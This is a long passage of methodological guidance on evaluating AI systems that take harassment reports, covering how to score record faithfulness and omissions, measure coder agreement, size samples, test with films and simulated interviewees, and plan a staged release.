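The pieces of the account have to come from the transcript, because a professional's summary isn't a reliable standard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 notes written by clinicians, taken from two collections that researchers use as answer keys. Every note differed from the transcript of its consultation in at least one way that mattered, and the average was seven to eleven such differences per note, depending on the collection.

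### Units, claims and three scores

An account unit is the smallest separate piece of information in an account. A claim is its counterpart in the record. The clinical checker *VeriFact* (2025) defines a claim as a phrase or sentence "that makes a single assertion". Scoring takes four steps.

1. Split the transcript into account units and mark the hedged ones. It's best to do this before looking at the record, which could influence what seems important.
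2. Split the record into claims, copying its exact words. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) recommends copying because software that paraphrases a claim may silently correct it.
3. Look for each claim in the transcript. It counts as supported if the person said it, contradicted if they said something incompatible, and unsupported if they said neither.
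4. Look for each account unit in the record, and mark it as preserved or missing.

Careless splitting also creates errors. In *MedScore* (2025), a method for checking medical answers, annotators mark claims that have lost a condition or modifier from the original sentence. In the supervisor message, "the employee said no to driving home with him" would be a bad unit because it drops the link to the shifts.

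The counts give three scores:

- Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the record
- Recall = preserved units ÷ all units in the account
- Hedge preservation = hedged units that the record keeps as hedged ÷ all hedged units in the account

Precision falls when the record adds or changes something, and recall falls when it leaves something out. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented content, defines "faithfulness" as the share of claims that are supported, which measures only precision, so a record could score 100 per cent and still omit most of the account.

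### Scoring the bad record

The bad record of the employee's message was "Sexual harassment by supervisor since March. Shifts changed. Poor sleep. Anxiety." The message has seven units.

| Account unit | Hedged? | Preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor keeps changing the employee's shifts | No | Yes |
| This has happened since the employee said no to driving home with him | No | No |
| "It's not really harassment, I suppose" | Yes | No |
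| The employee hasn't been sleeping | No | Yes |
| The employee's chest goes tight at the sight of his car | No | No |
| "I think it started in March" | Yes | No, because the doubt has gone and the date now belongs to the harassment |
| "Maybe before" | Yes | No |

The record makes five claims. The transcript supports "shifts changed" and "poor sleep". It weakly contradicts "sexual harassment", because the employee doubted that what happened was harassment. It doesn't support "anxiety" or the claim that the harassment began in March. Precision is therefore 2/5 (40 per cent). Recall is 2/7 (29 per cent), and hedge preservation is 0/3.

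A lenient scorer might accept March, since the employee did mention it, and get 3/5 and 3/7. The institution should write rules for such cases before scoring begins. It can also let scorers record doubt. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) places several grades between "explicitly supported" and "contradicting", including "ambiguous", and a second person could review any claim given that grade.

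None of the scores means much alone. A record containing only "Shifts changed" would have a precision of 100 per cent but a recall of 1/7. A copy of the whole message would score perfectly on all three without saving anyone time, so the scores are only useful for comparing records of similar length.

### One missing unit can lose the complaint

Suppose two better records each preserve six of the seven units, a recall of 86 per cent. The first omits the lost sleep, but a caseworker can still see what the complaint is about. The second omits the refusal to drive home with the supervisor, so the caseworker would see only a dispute about a rota.

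Weighting the units can separate the two records. If the refusal counts for six points and every other unit for one, the total is 12, so the first record scores 11/12 (92 per cent) and the second 6/12 (50 per cent). But the six is arbitrary, and in a long account with many minor units, a weighted average can stay high even if the record omits the one important fact. A safer measure is the share of records with at least one critical error, which is a loss or invention that could change who may see the report, how soon someone reads it or what an investigator looks into. In the supervisor message, the refusal and the tight chest are clearly critical, and the doubt about harassment probably is too.

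People and models need a written definition of "critical" to apply it consistently. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the severity of details without one, the models' agreement was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, but the researchers had also changed one or both of the models and the set of details, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rubric alone. Two clinicians, one of whom co-wrote the study, later applied the rubric to different findings. They matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

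### How software matches claims and units

Developers mostly use three kinds of software for the matching. One is an entailment model, which predicts whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Usually the source is the premise and the generated text is the hypothesis, as *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes. Swapping them checks recall, because the model then tests whether the record implies each account unit. These models are small and cheap to run, but early ones trained on general examples did poorly on summaries.

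A question-answering check turns each claim in the record into a question, answers it from the transcript and compares that answer with the record's. To find omissions, the check can also take questions from the transcript and try to answer them from the record. For example, "What happened before the shifts started changing?" can be answered from the employee's message but not from the bad record.

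A language-model judge is a general model that is given the two texts and instructions for comparing them. It handles unusual wording better but costs more, and different judges often gave conflicting results in the triage tests.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, tested several checkers on 12 sets of labelled claims, using a score out of 100 that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. AlignScore, a small specialised model, averaged 75.6, GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1, and the researchers' own model, which is small enough to run cheaply, averaged 86.4. On meeting summaries, which are closer to an intake conversation than most of the other sets, GPT-5.2 scored 79.8 and the researchers' model scored 87.2. Even a good checker still gets a fair number of claims wrong. All 12 sets test only whether a claim has support, so they can't show whether a checker would notice that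 something is missing from a record.

### Why omissions are harder to catch than additions

A checker can look up an added claim in the transcript, but to find an omission they have to go through the whole account, decide what matters and search the record for each item. Omissions also seem to be the more common error, as they were in the tests of AI scribes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of medical charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five inventions.

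Researchers first measured the problem outside medicine. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original text and an edited copy. Three models found almost every line inserted into poems, but did far worse at naming lines that had been removed. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models' attention mechanism, which links pieces of text to each other, has nothing to link to at a gap. Performance improved greatly when a marker replaced each missing line. A checker of intake records can't add such markers, because nobody knows where the gaps are.

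Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each a clean note and a copy with one error. They tested eight versions of a language-model judge and counted how often each scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the rate was 79 to 94 per cent when the error was an addition or alteration, but 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions, taking several votes and optimising the prompt with software did not produce a usable detector.

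Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one worked better than asking whether anything was missing. The table shows how often four methods flagged a single note when they had no clean copy to compare it with.

| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged complete notes by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives a score from 0 to 10 (best version) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
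| Judge answers yes or no, once | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| List the facts and check them, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| List the facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |

If 100 of 1,000 records lacked an important fact, the single prompt that lists and checks facts would, at these rates, flag about 37 of them, along with 56 complete records. It would miss the other 63. The prompt is useful for finding extra cases to read, but an institution that checked only the flagged records would badly underestimate its errors.

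The real rates could be better or worse. The ordinary judges had to answer briefly, without step-by-step reasoning. A judge from the Gemini family found about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms. Fox and colleagues chose the thresholds for the two better methods after seeing results, and found that thresholds from the benchmark did not carry over to real notes. The lead researcher works at Composo, a company that runs judges of this kind.

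*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) gives the main finding some support, though. In that study, people labelled the errors in 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI. When asked about one turn at a time, GPT-5 recognised summaries that had skipped a whole turn with 83 per cent balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50. Asking about each turn separately is much like checking a list of facts.

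Both of Fox and colleagues' better methods failed when a note omitted a fact from its proper place but repeated it elsewhere. An intake record with separate layers could easily have this fault. If the program's interpretation mentions a refusal and the summary does not, a checker that reads both will find the refusal and pass the record. The checker should compare only the summary with the transcript.

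Two other approaches avoid asking a judge what matters. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences clinicians would carry into a summary, then checked whether AI summaries included them. Of the method's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries, an average of 5.6 were meaningful omissions according to at least one of two clinicians, compared with 3.3 for a method that used a language model throughout. Both clinicians considered only 2.8 meaningful. Nobody counted the omissions that the method missed. An employer could train a similar model on old case summaries, but if caseworkers had always left out details like the supervisor's car, the model would learn to leave them out too.

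*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) looks for omissions by changing one fact in the source and measuring how much the summary's probability falls under a language model. If someone changed "driving home with him" to "working late" and the record stayed just as probable, the record probably never mentioned the drive. In a test with 80 pairs of summaries, the best version of the method ranked a summary with an omission as more suspect than a complete one about 83 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for an entailment check. But harmless rewording of the source also changes the probabilities, and after the researchers adjusted for that, the method's figure fell to about 60 per cent.

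### Paraphrases that change blame or certainty

"Shifts changed" passes an entailment check because it follows from "the supervisor keeps changing the shifts". But it omits who changed them and that it keeps happening. A vague claim nearly always follows from a specific one, so the check has to run in both directions. "Shifts changed" fails the reverse check because it doesn't imply that the supervisor keeps changing them. With the two-way check, the bad record's recall falls from 2/7 to 1/7.

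A record can also shift blame the other way. "The supervisor changed the shifts as punishment" invents a motive, which a good checker should catch. "The supervisor keeps changing the employee's shifts" is harder to catch because the employee wrote almost exactly that. But without "the employee writes that", the record presents it as the institution's own finding. Ramnath and colleagues found that about a fifth of their summaries presented a speaker's claim as fact. GPT-5 was fairly good at spotting this (78 per cent balanced accuracy), but it scored only 55 per cent on changes of meaning in general.

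A summary can keep a finding but change how certain it was. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise or simplify 1,200 clinical documents. When a model kept a diagnosis or finding, it kept the original level of certainty only 34 to 46 per cent of the time, and it turned about two in five into definite statements. Explicit instructions to preserve uncertainty raised the best result to 63 per cent. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity between texts, stayed at around 82 per cent under all conditions, so a developer who relied on it would have missed these changes. The percentages are rough because the researchers used rules to find the hedges, and reviewers judged those rules 82 per cent accurate.

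*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in single sentences. Most of the five models tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a sentence's certainty as to lower it. One Claude model raised it in 20 per cent of medical examples after one paraphrase and in 40 per cent after five. This is another reason to write the summary straight from the transcript.

Their way of measuring certainty would suit intake. A judge sees the two texts without knowing which is the original and decides which is more certain. The judge then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, and conflicting answers count as a tie. Before this, ordinary code can do a cruder check by finding phrases such as "I think", "maybe" and "I suppose" in the transcript and looking for them in the matching line of the summary. This check will miss unusual hedges, but it would have caught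 all three in the supervisor message.

### What people need to check

Someone has to establish whether the software's scores are right. In double coding, two people score the same records without seeing each other's answers, and a third settles the differences. The two should report more than the percentage on which they agreed, because they can agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

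kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 90 of 100 units as preserved and ten as missing, and they agree on 88. If they had marked units at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. The missing units are the ones that matter, and the coders agree on only four of them.

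Trained people do somewhat better than that, but not perfectly. In Lin and colleagues' study, two clinicians judged whether a summary covered each of 300 sentences directly, indirectly or not at all. They agreed on 81 per cent of the sentences, with a weighted kappa of 0.65. People agree much less about certainty. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts was more certain, agreement was about 0.25 on a scale similar to kappa. To check hedges, an institution should average several people's answers or ask only whether the hedge is still there.

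Coders also miss things. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians reviewed AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays, and without help they found 50.4 per cent of the important omissions. When software highlighted likely omissions, the clinicians and the software together found 79 per cent in the same time, about 11 minutes per review. The study included only 75 reviews and used an AI model to determine what counted as an omission. It still seems sensible to give coders the software's suggestions, preferably after they have made their own list of omissions.

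A good average can hide bad results for a small group. Bedi and colleagues' method comes with a statistical guarantee about missed errors, but they warn that the guarantee doesn't apply to subgroups. Suppose 95 per cent of reports are in English and 5 per cent are translated, and critical errors occur in 2 per cent of the English reports and 20 per cent of the translated ones. The overall rate is 2.9 per cent, which looks acceptable. A random sample of 100 reports would include about five translated ones, too few to reveal the problem.

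The institution should draw a separate sample from each group of reports, then weight the results by each group's share of all reports to get the overall rate. The obvious first grouping is by language, and the coders must be able to read the original accounts. Voice and text need separate samples, as do very short and very long accounts. If people have chosen to give their age, disability or ethnicity, the institution can check those groups too, but it shouldn't guess these details from the way someone writes.

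Even coders who make no mistakes can only compare the record with the person's words. Only the employee knows, for example, what "since" meant in "since I said no". A caseworker who has a safe way to reach the person can ask, "What, if anything, in this record is different from what you meant?" The answers will come mostly from people who are willing to talk to the institution again, so they can't give an error rate for everyone. But they can reveal misunderstandings that comparing the record with a transcript would miss. Coders should log these misunderstandings separately from copying errors.

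### How many records to check

Suppose an employer wants to be confident that fewer than 1 in 100 records contain a critical error. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no such record in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The employer wants that chance to be no more than 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The coders have to check 299 records and find no critical errors before the employer can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of critical errors is below 1 per cent. Dividing three by the rate gives nearly the same number, 300. Bedi and colleagues use this arithmetic to show that their method needs at least 19 documents for a limit of 15 per cent.

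| Rate to rule out | Records needed, with no critical error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the employer accepts one critical error, the sample for a 1 per cent limit rises to 473 records. It has to decide this beforehand, because anyone who keeps adding records until the result looks good will eventually pass by luck. Estimating the error rate takes more records than ruling out a high one. If the true rate is about 1 per cent, the employer needs roughly 1,520 records to measure it to within half a percentage point.

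All these numbers hold only if coders notice every critical error. If they catch only half, as the unaided clinicians did with omissions, a true rate of 1 per cent will look like 0.5 per cent, and the employer will need 598 clean records instead of 299. At 11 minutes each, that is about 110 hours of reading, though most intake reports are shorter than a hospital file. With two coders per record, the sample could fall to 398 if each coder's misses were independent of the other's, but they probably tend to miss the same things.

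The calculation also applies to each group separately. If only 40 people a year report in Polish, the employer should check all 40 records. Even if the coders find no errors and miss none, the error rate for Polish speakers who report next year could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

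## Checking whether the interview itself shaped the account

A record can match its transcript perfectly and still miss what the person came to say, because the transcript contains only what they had a chance to say in the conversation. Suppose the system had given the employee a menu. They might have chosen "scheduling dispute", listed three changed shifts and typed "March" in the date field. A record of those answers would have perfect precision and recall against the transcript, but both would omit the refused drive home. A leading question such as "Did he pressure you?" can instead add claims to the account, because a faithful record will include whatever the employee agreed to.

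To find these problems, a developer has to look at the questions and compare what people told the system with what they knew or would have told a different system.

### Who introduced each detail

The easiest check requires only transcripts. A coder labels each question by type, then identifies whether the person or the system first mentioned each detail in the account.

Software can do most of the labelling. Szojka's team trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on questions from 1,435 forensic interviews and 416 court testimonies of children in sexual abuse cases. The model sorts the questioner's utterances into invitations, directive questions, option-posing questions and remarks that aren't questions, such as "uh-huh". On 52,354 utterances held back from training, its labels matched those of human coders 95 per cent of the time (kappa 0.93). Two new coders then reviewed the disagreements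 without knowing who had chosen which label. Their labels matched the software's in 59 per cent of cases and the original coders' in 38 per cent. The original coders had often mistaken cued invitations for directive questions. Correcting the human labels raised agreement to 98 per cent, but the team corrected only the disagreements, so the figure could not have fallen.

That is closer agreement than people usually reach with each other. In *Online Simulation Training of Child Sexual Abuse Interviews With Feedback*, human coders using a different set of categories agreed on 74 per cent of questions (kappa 0.63).

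A general model with written instructions does less well. When Järvilehto and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort questions, it was right about 85 per cent of the time, excluding questions that fitted no category. They had to hide the category names from it because it kept classing yes-or-no questions as "open". Rare categories are harder. *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* tested an AI coder on counselling conversations, and the coder found none of the "complex reflections", in which a counsellor restates what someone said and adds meaning to it. An intake system should avoid such replies, so a coder that can't find them is of limited use.

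The RoBERTa model has two gaps that matter for chatbots. Its training labels cover only the last question in a turn, so three questions asked together would look like one. It also has no category for suggestive questions. *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children's Advocacy Centers* does include a category for leading questions, and coders can agree well on it. But that category covers tag questions and statements presented as questions, which a coder can recognise without reading the rest of the conversation.

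To help find details that the system introduced, an ordinary program can list each word in its messages that the person hadn't yet used. A coder then decides whether each word adds anything to the account. Saying "rota" instead of "shifts" adds nothing, but "pressure" does. The table traces four details from an invented continuation of the employee's conversation.

| Detail in the account | Where it came from | How to count it |
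|---|---|---|
| The employee said no to driving home with the supervisor | The employee's first message | The employee's |
| The supervisor pressured the employee | The system's question "Did he pressure you?" | The system's |
| Nobody at work has touched the employee in an unwanted way | The standard question that everyone gets | Separately, because the institution chose to ask it |
| The harassment began in March | The employee used both words, and the system put them together | The system's |

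The last row is easy to miss because every word in it is the employee's. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a patient has had low mood for five months and has seen less of other people for six. An interviewer who asks about "these six months of low mood" has attached the duration of one problem to the other. The coder therefore has to trace both the details and the links between them.

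If the final account has 20 details and the system introduced one that the person accepted, the system's share is 5 per cent. As with errors in the record, whether that detail was critical matters more than the percentage. Tracing can't show whether the detail is false, since the supervisor may well have pressured the employee. It also can't find anything that neither side mentioned.

### Films with known facts

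A mock-event study can find missing and false details because the researchers know what happened. Sun and colleagues showed children a film with behaviour that could look abusive in another setting. This is worth copying because an intake system can wrongly turn something ambiguous into an accusation.

An employer could make a film in which a supervisor offers an employee a lift, the employee declines, and a new rota goes up the next day. The intake system's schema should have no label for these events. Half the viewers, chosen at random, would report what they saw to the intake system, and the other half would write in a blank box under the words "Tell me what happened". A week later, all the viewers would describe the film again to someone who didn't know which group they had been in, which would show whether any distortion had lasted.

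The number of viewers depends on the size of the difference the employer wants to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs this many in each group:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

Sun and colleagues had 40 children in one group and 38 in the other, so they could easily have missed a difference of that size.

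Participants are watching a film and have nothing at stake, however many of them take part. They have also agreed to give an account, so the study can't show who would have closed the page. The error rate could be higher or lower than in real reports, because real memories may have faded for months but may also be stronger for the central part of a frightening event. The employer therefore can't use the study to estimate errors in real reports, but can use it to reject a system, because one that distorts people's accounts of a two-minute film should not take reports of abuse.

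### Simulated people with a hidden account

A language model can play a person who has something to report. The developer writes the hidden account, so they know everything the system failed to draw out, and they can repeat the conversation hundreds of times without upsetting anyone.

In the supervisor case, the hidden account might add to the first message that the supervisor has asked about the drive twice more and that the employee told a colleague in April. The simulated employee would mention the repeated requests only if the system invited them to say more about the refusal. Other hidden accounts should fit no category, such as one from someone whose colleagues stopped speaking to them after they backed another person's complaint. The developer can then measure how much of each hidden account reached the transcript and check whether the transcript contains anything the hidden account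 doesn't.

That works only if the simulated person sticks to the hidden account, and many don't. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. An "adaptive but vulnerable" interviewee responds to the interviewer's manner but also adopts the interviewer's false assumptions. A "faithful but rigid" one keeps to the facts but gives much the same answer to a kind interviewer as to a harsh one. In their own design, the interviewer's messages can change how much the simulated patient reveals but not the facts, and a second step checks each answer against the patient's profile.

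The test of the new design for simulating patients used 30 patient profiles in Chinese and interviews of 25 turns. Two language models scored how well the answers kept to the profile, on a scale from 1 to 5. One gave the new design 3.7 and four older designs between 1.3 and 2.7. The other gave the new design 2.3 and the older ones between 1.0 and 1.4. The model that gave the higher scores had also generated the patients' answers, and no mental health expert reviewed the scores. A developer who finds an invented detail in a transcript should therefore check whether it came from the simulated patient before attributing it to the intake system.

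Real people sometimes accept false suggestions, so a simulated person who never does is also unrealistic, and would make a system that asks leading questions look safe. The developer can avoid this by counting every unsupported detail the system offers, whether or not the simulated person accepts it.

Simulated people also tend to be more even in tone than real ones. Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, built simulated witnesses from 300 transcripts of depositions and trial testimony in US opioid litigation. Across a whole interview, the simulated testimony varied less in emotional tone than the real testimony. Three lawyers each compared about 50 short passages of real and simulated answers. Two found the simulated passage more plausible slightly more often than the real one. The third picked the real passage 45 times out of 50 and called the other five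 a tie, but had worked on deposition simulators and probably knew what to look for.

The simulated witnesses' answers averaged 176 words for open questions and 87 for closed ones. This difference isn't independent evidence in favor of open questions, because the designers had written rules for how each kind of question affects the witness, including one that makes the witness give shorter answers to leading questions.

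Researchers have no agreed standard for testing how realistic simulators are. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with actors, because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) uses three doctors playing patients. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, points out that even therapy transcripts would be a poor standard, since people write to chatbots more directly than they talk to therapists. It also warns that simulated users may reproduce stereotypes, so a developer can't show that a system treats a minority group fairly by testing it with a model that imitates members of that group.

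Weak questions may be the hardest fault to find by testing with simulated people. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 researchers practised their interviews on simulated participants. The practice helped them spot gaps and write better follow-up questions, but they also saw a risk that it would hide weak questions. A model can fluently answer a question that would leave a tired, frightened person with nothing to say. The developer should make some simulated people answer "I don't know" or send three words at a time, as reluctant people do.

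### The same words after a different conversation

Many tests of chatbots use a single message, but a chatbot's reply can depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, measured this with a method they call TraDE (Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation). They had a language model play people who revealed more or less about themselves, on a scale from public facts to emotional vulnerability. After each conversation, they sent the chatbot the same test message, then compared its replies across the different histories.

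They tested four chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 kinds of behaviour. The replies differed significantly in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3 per cent), after correction for multiple comparisons. Whether the chatbot accepted or challenged the user's view of events differed most often, in 18 of 32 comparisons. One simulated user wrote about concentrating on work and climbing. The chatbot called this "smart and protective" after a conversation that had grown personal gradually, but after one that had been painful throughout, it called it a "shield" against what the user was "really" feeling.

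The amount of painful disclosure seemed to matter more than its order or its single deepest moment. Of 38 differences present just after a deep disclosure, 30 remained after four turns of ordinary conversation, though typically at a little over half their original size. In one of these conversations, a user who had earlier mentioned panic attacks said they needed to find the instructions for a project, and GPT-5.6 Sol told them what to do if searching set off another attack.

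A thoughtful interviewer would, to some extent, use what a person has already disclosed to interpret what they say next, and a chatbot that forgot the person's panic attacks would be worse. But in an intake conversation, someone who has described an assault may then mention that their work shift was changed, and the system may treat the change as part of the assault before the person has connected the two. A developer can test for this by placing the same sentence about shifts at the start of some conversations and after a painful disclosure in others, then checking whether the person or the system made the connection.

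Kwok and colleagues used simulated users and had language models judge the replies. They did not test whether the differences affect what people say next, which is what an intake designer most needs to know.

### A randomised comparison with real reports

Only real reports can show how people with something at stake behave. The most useful trial would randomly assign people to account-first or form-first intake. In account-first intake, people would write freely and a program would then suggest categories. In form-first intake, they would choose a category and fill in the fields, then get the same free-text box. Everyone would have the same safety check, phone number and caseworkers, so only the order would differ. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

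Participants have to be randomly assigned to a version. Otherwise the trial would have the same weakness as the Limbic Access comparison, in which patients chose their own route.

| What to compare | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What people tell | Critical details that the person mentioned first | A longer account isn't necessarily a truer one |
| Who gives up | People who start but never send a report | Some will have phoned instead |
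| What people correct later | Changes at read-back and in a caseworker's follow-up call | More corrections may mean that people felt freer to object |
| What the institution acts on | Reports that lead to a first step within ten working days | A neat record may prompt action even if it is wrong |

The analysis has to include everyone who started the interview, in the group they were randomly assigned to. Suppose the opening menu drives away 300 of 1,000 people, mostly those who weren't sure their experience counted. The remaining 700 reports would be clearer than average and easier to act on. Anyone who compared only the submitted reports would conclude that the menu worked better.

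A trial like this needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in drop-out from 20 to 25 per cent. Few employers get that many reports in a year, so several would have to pool theirs. The trial would compare the consequences of two designs, but it couldn't show which accounts were true. A caseworker would have to make a follow-up call to find out whatever both designs had missed.

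### How far people agree about trauma-informed replies

None of these tests measures whether the system treated people well, so institutions may want experts to rate its replies. Tabassum and colleagues had three people rate 250 chatbot answers to victims of stalking and other abuse through technology. Two had backgrounds in social work and experience supporting victims, and the third was a computer scientist trained to support them. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.

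| What they rated | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Information about where to get support | 0.70 |
| Empathy | 0.63 |
| Voice and choice (whether the answer leaves decisions to the person) | 0.36 |
| Bias, such as blaming the victim | 0.30 |
| Whether the advice takes account of danger | 0.27 |

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. Only the rating for support information meets that standard, and the rating for empathy falls just short.

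The figure for bias is less alarming than it looks. Tabassum and colleagues also report 0.96 for bias on a different measure, Gwet's AC1. Figures like these can come from very few cases. If two raters each find bias in three of 100 answers but overlap on only one, they agree on 96 answers, which gives an alpha of about 0.3 and an AC1 of about 0.96. The raters agree that bias is rare but not on which answers contain it. An institution could use such ratings to estimate roughly how common bias is, but it should have someone look at every answer that any rater flagged.

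The low agreement on voice and choice has no such excuse, because the raters used a five-point scale and no second measure tells a better story. Averaging several raters would help. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, estimates the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If alpha is used as r, three raters raise reliability from 0.36 to about 0.63, and reaching 0.8 would take about seven. With three raters, an institution could compare the averages of two versions over a few hundred replies, but it couldn't fairly pass or fail a single conversation or base a release decision on the difference between scores of 3.9 and 4.1.

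It is often better to replace the rating with something people can count. Almost anyone can agree on whether a message had a skip button, whether the system asked again after someone skipped a question, and whether it gave a reason for asking about clothing. These checks cover less than "voice and choice" does, but a developer knows what to fix when one fails. Empathy is harder to break down into checks like these, and Tabassum and colleagues decided against having software rate it.

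### An evaluation plan for one system

An employer preparing to release the system that takes the supervisor complaint should start with scripted tests, so that no real person encounters a fault that a script could have found. The thresholds are judgements, and the employer should write them down before it sees any results.

| Order | Test | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 differently worded messages that clearly state a present danger | The system alerts someone every time | With no misses, the employer can rule out a miss rate of 1 per cent for messages like these |
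| 2 | Simulated people with 60 hidden accounts, 20 of which fit no category | The system offers no unsupported critical detail and forces no account into a category | 60 clean conversations rule out a rate of 5 per cent, which is enough to justify testing with volunteers |
| 3 | The film study, with at least 63 people in each group | The results rule out a fall of five percentage points in accuracy, compared with a blank box | A prompt first account raised later accuracy by about that much in the ChatCharlie experiment, so a larger loss would cancel the benefit |
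| 4 | A pilot of 299 real reports, with a caseworker reading every transcript | No record has a critical error, and the system introduces no critical detail | This is the first test of the 1 per cent limit on real accounts |
| 5 | The randomised comparison, with other employers | The results rule out a drop-out rate five points higher than with form-first intake | Five points would mean 50 more lost reports for every 1,000 people who start |

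In the second test, the employer should also move some details from the start of the conversation to just after a painful disclosure, as in the TraDE experiments. If the system fails and the developer fixes it, the next round needs new messages and new hidden accounts, because the developer will have adjusted the system to the old ones.

However good its average scores are, a system shouldn't be released if it misses a plainly stated danger, adds a critical detail to someone's account, lets the accused person open the report, or sends an alert when nobody is on duty to answer it. It also isn't ready if it asks again after someone has declined to answer. A middling empathy score shouldn't block release, because raters don't agree well enough on empathy.

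After release, the employer should record which message people leave at, without reading the drafts they chose not to send. If many leave at the question about touching, its wording or its place in the conversation may be wrong. Some people who leave will have found what they needed or phoned instead, so the employer should also count calls to that number. Each month, coders should trace the details in a sample of reports, including some from the longest conversations, where a model has the most history to react to.

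The employer should compare drop-out, corrections and action taken across languages, between voice and text, and across any other groups people have chosen to say they belong to. It should look into differences affecting small groups before the numbers are conclusive. If 20 per cent of English speakers leave before sending a report and 14 of 40 Polish speakers do (35 per cent), the true rate for Polish speakers could be from about 22 to 50 per cent. Getting a precise figure might take years, but a Polish-speaking caseworker could go through the conversation in an afternoon and find any question that sounds like an accusation in translation.

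A supplier may also replace the model without any visible change. The employer's contract should require notice of this, and the first two tests should be run again before anyone talks to the new model. The same applies when someone edits the prompt or adds a label to the schema, since one new sentence in a prompt can change what the system asks.
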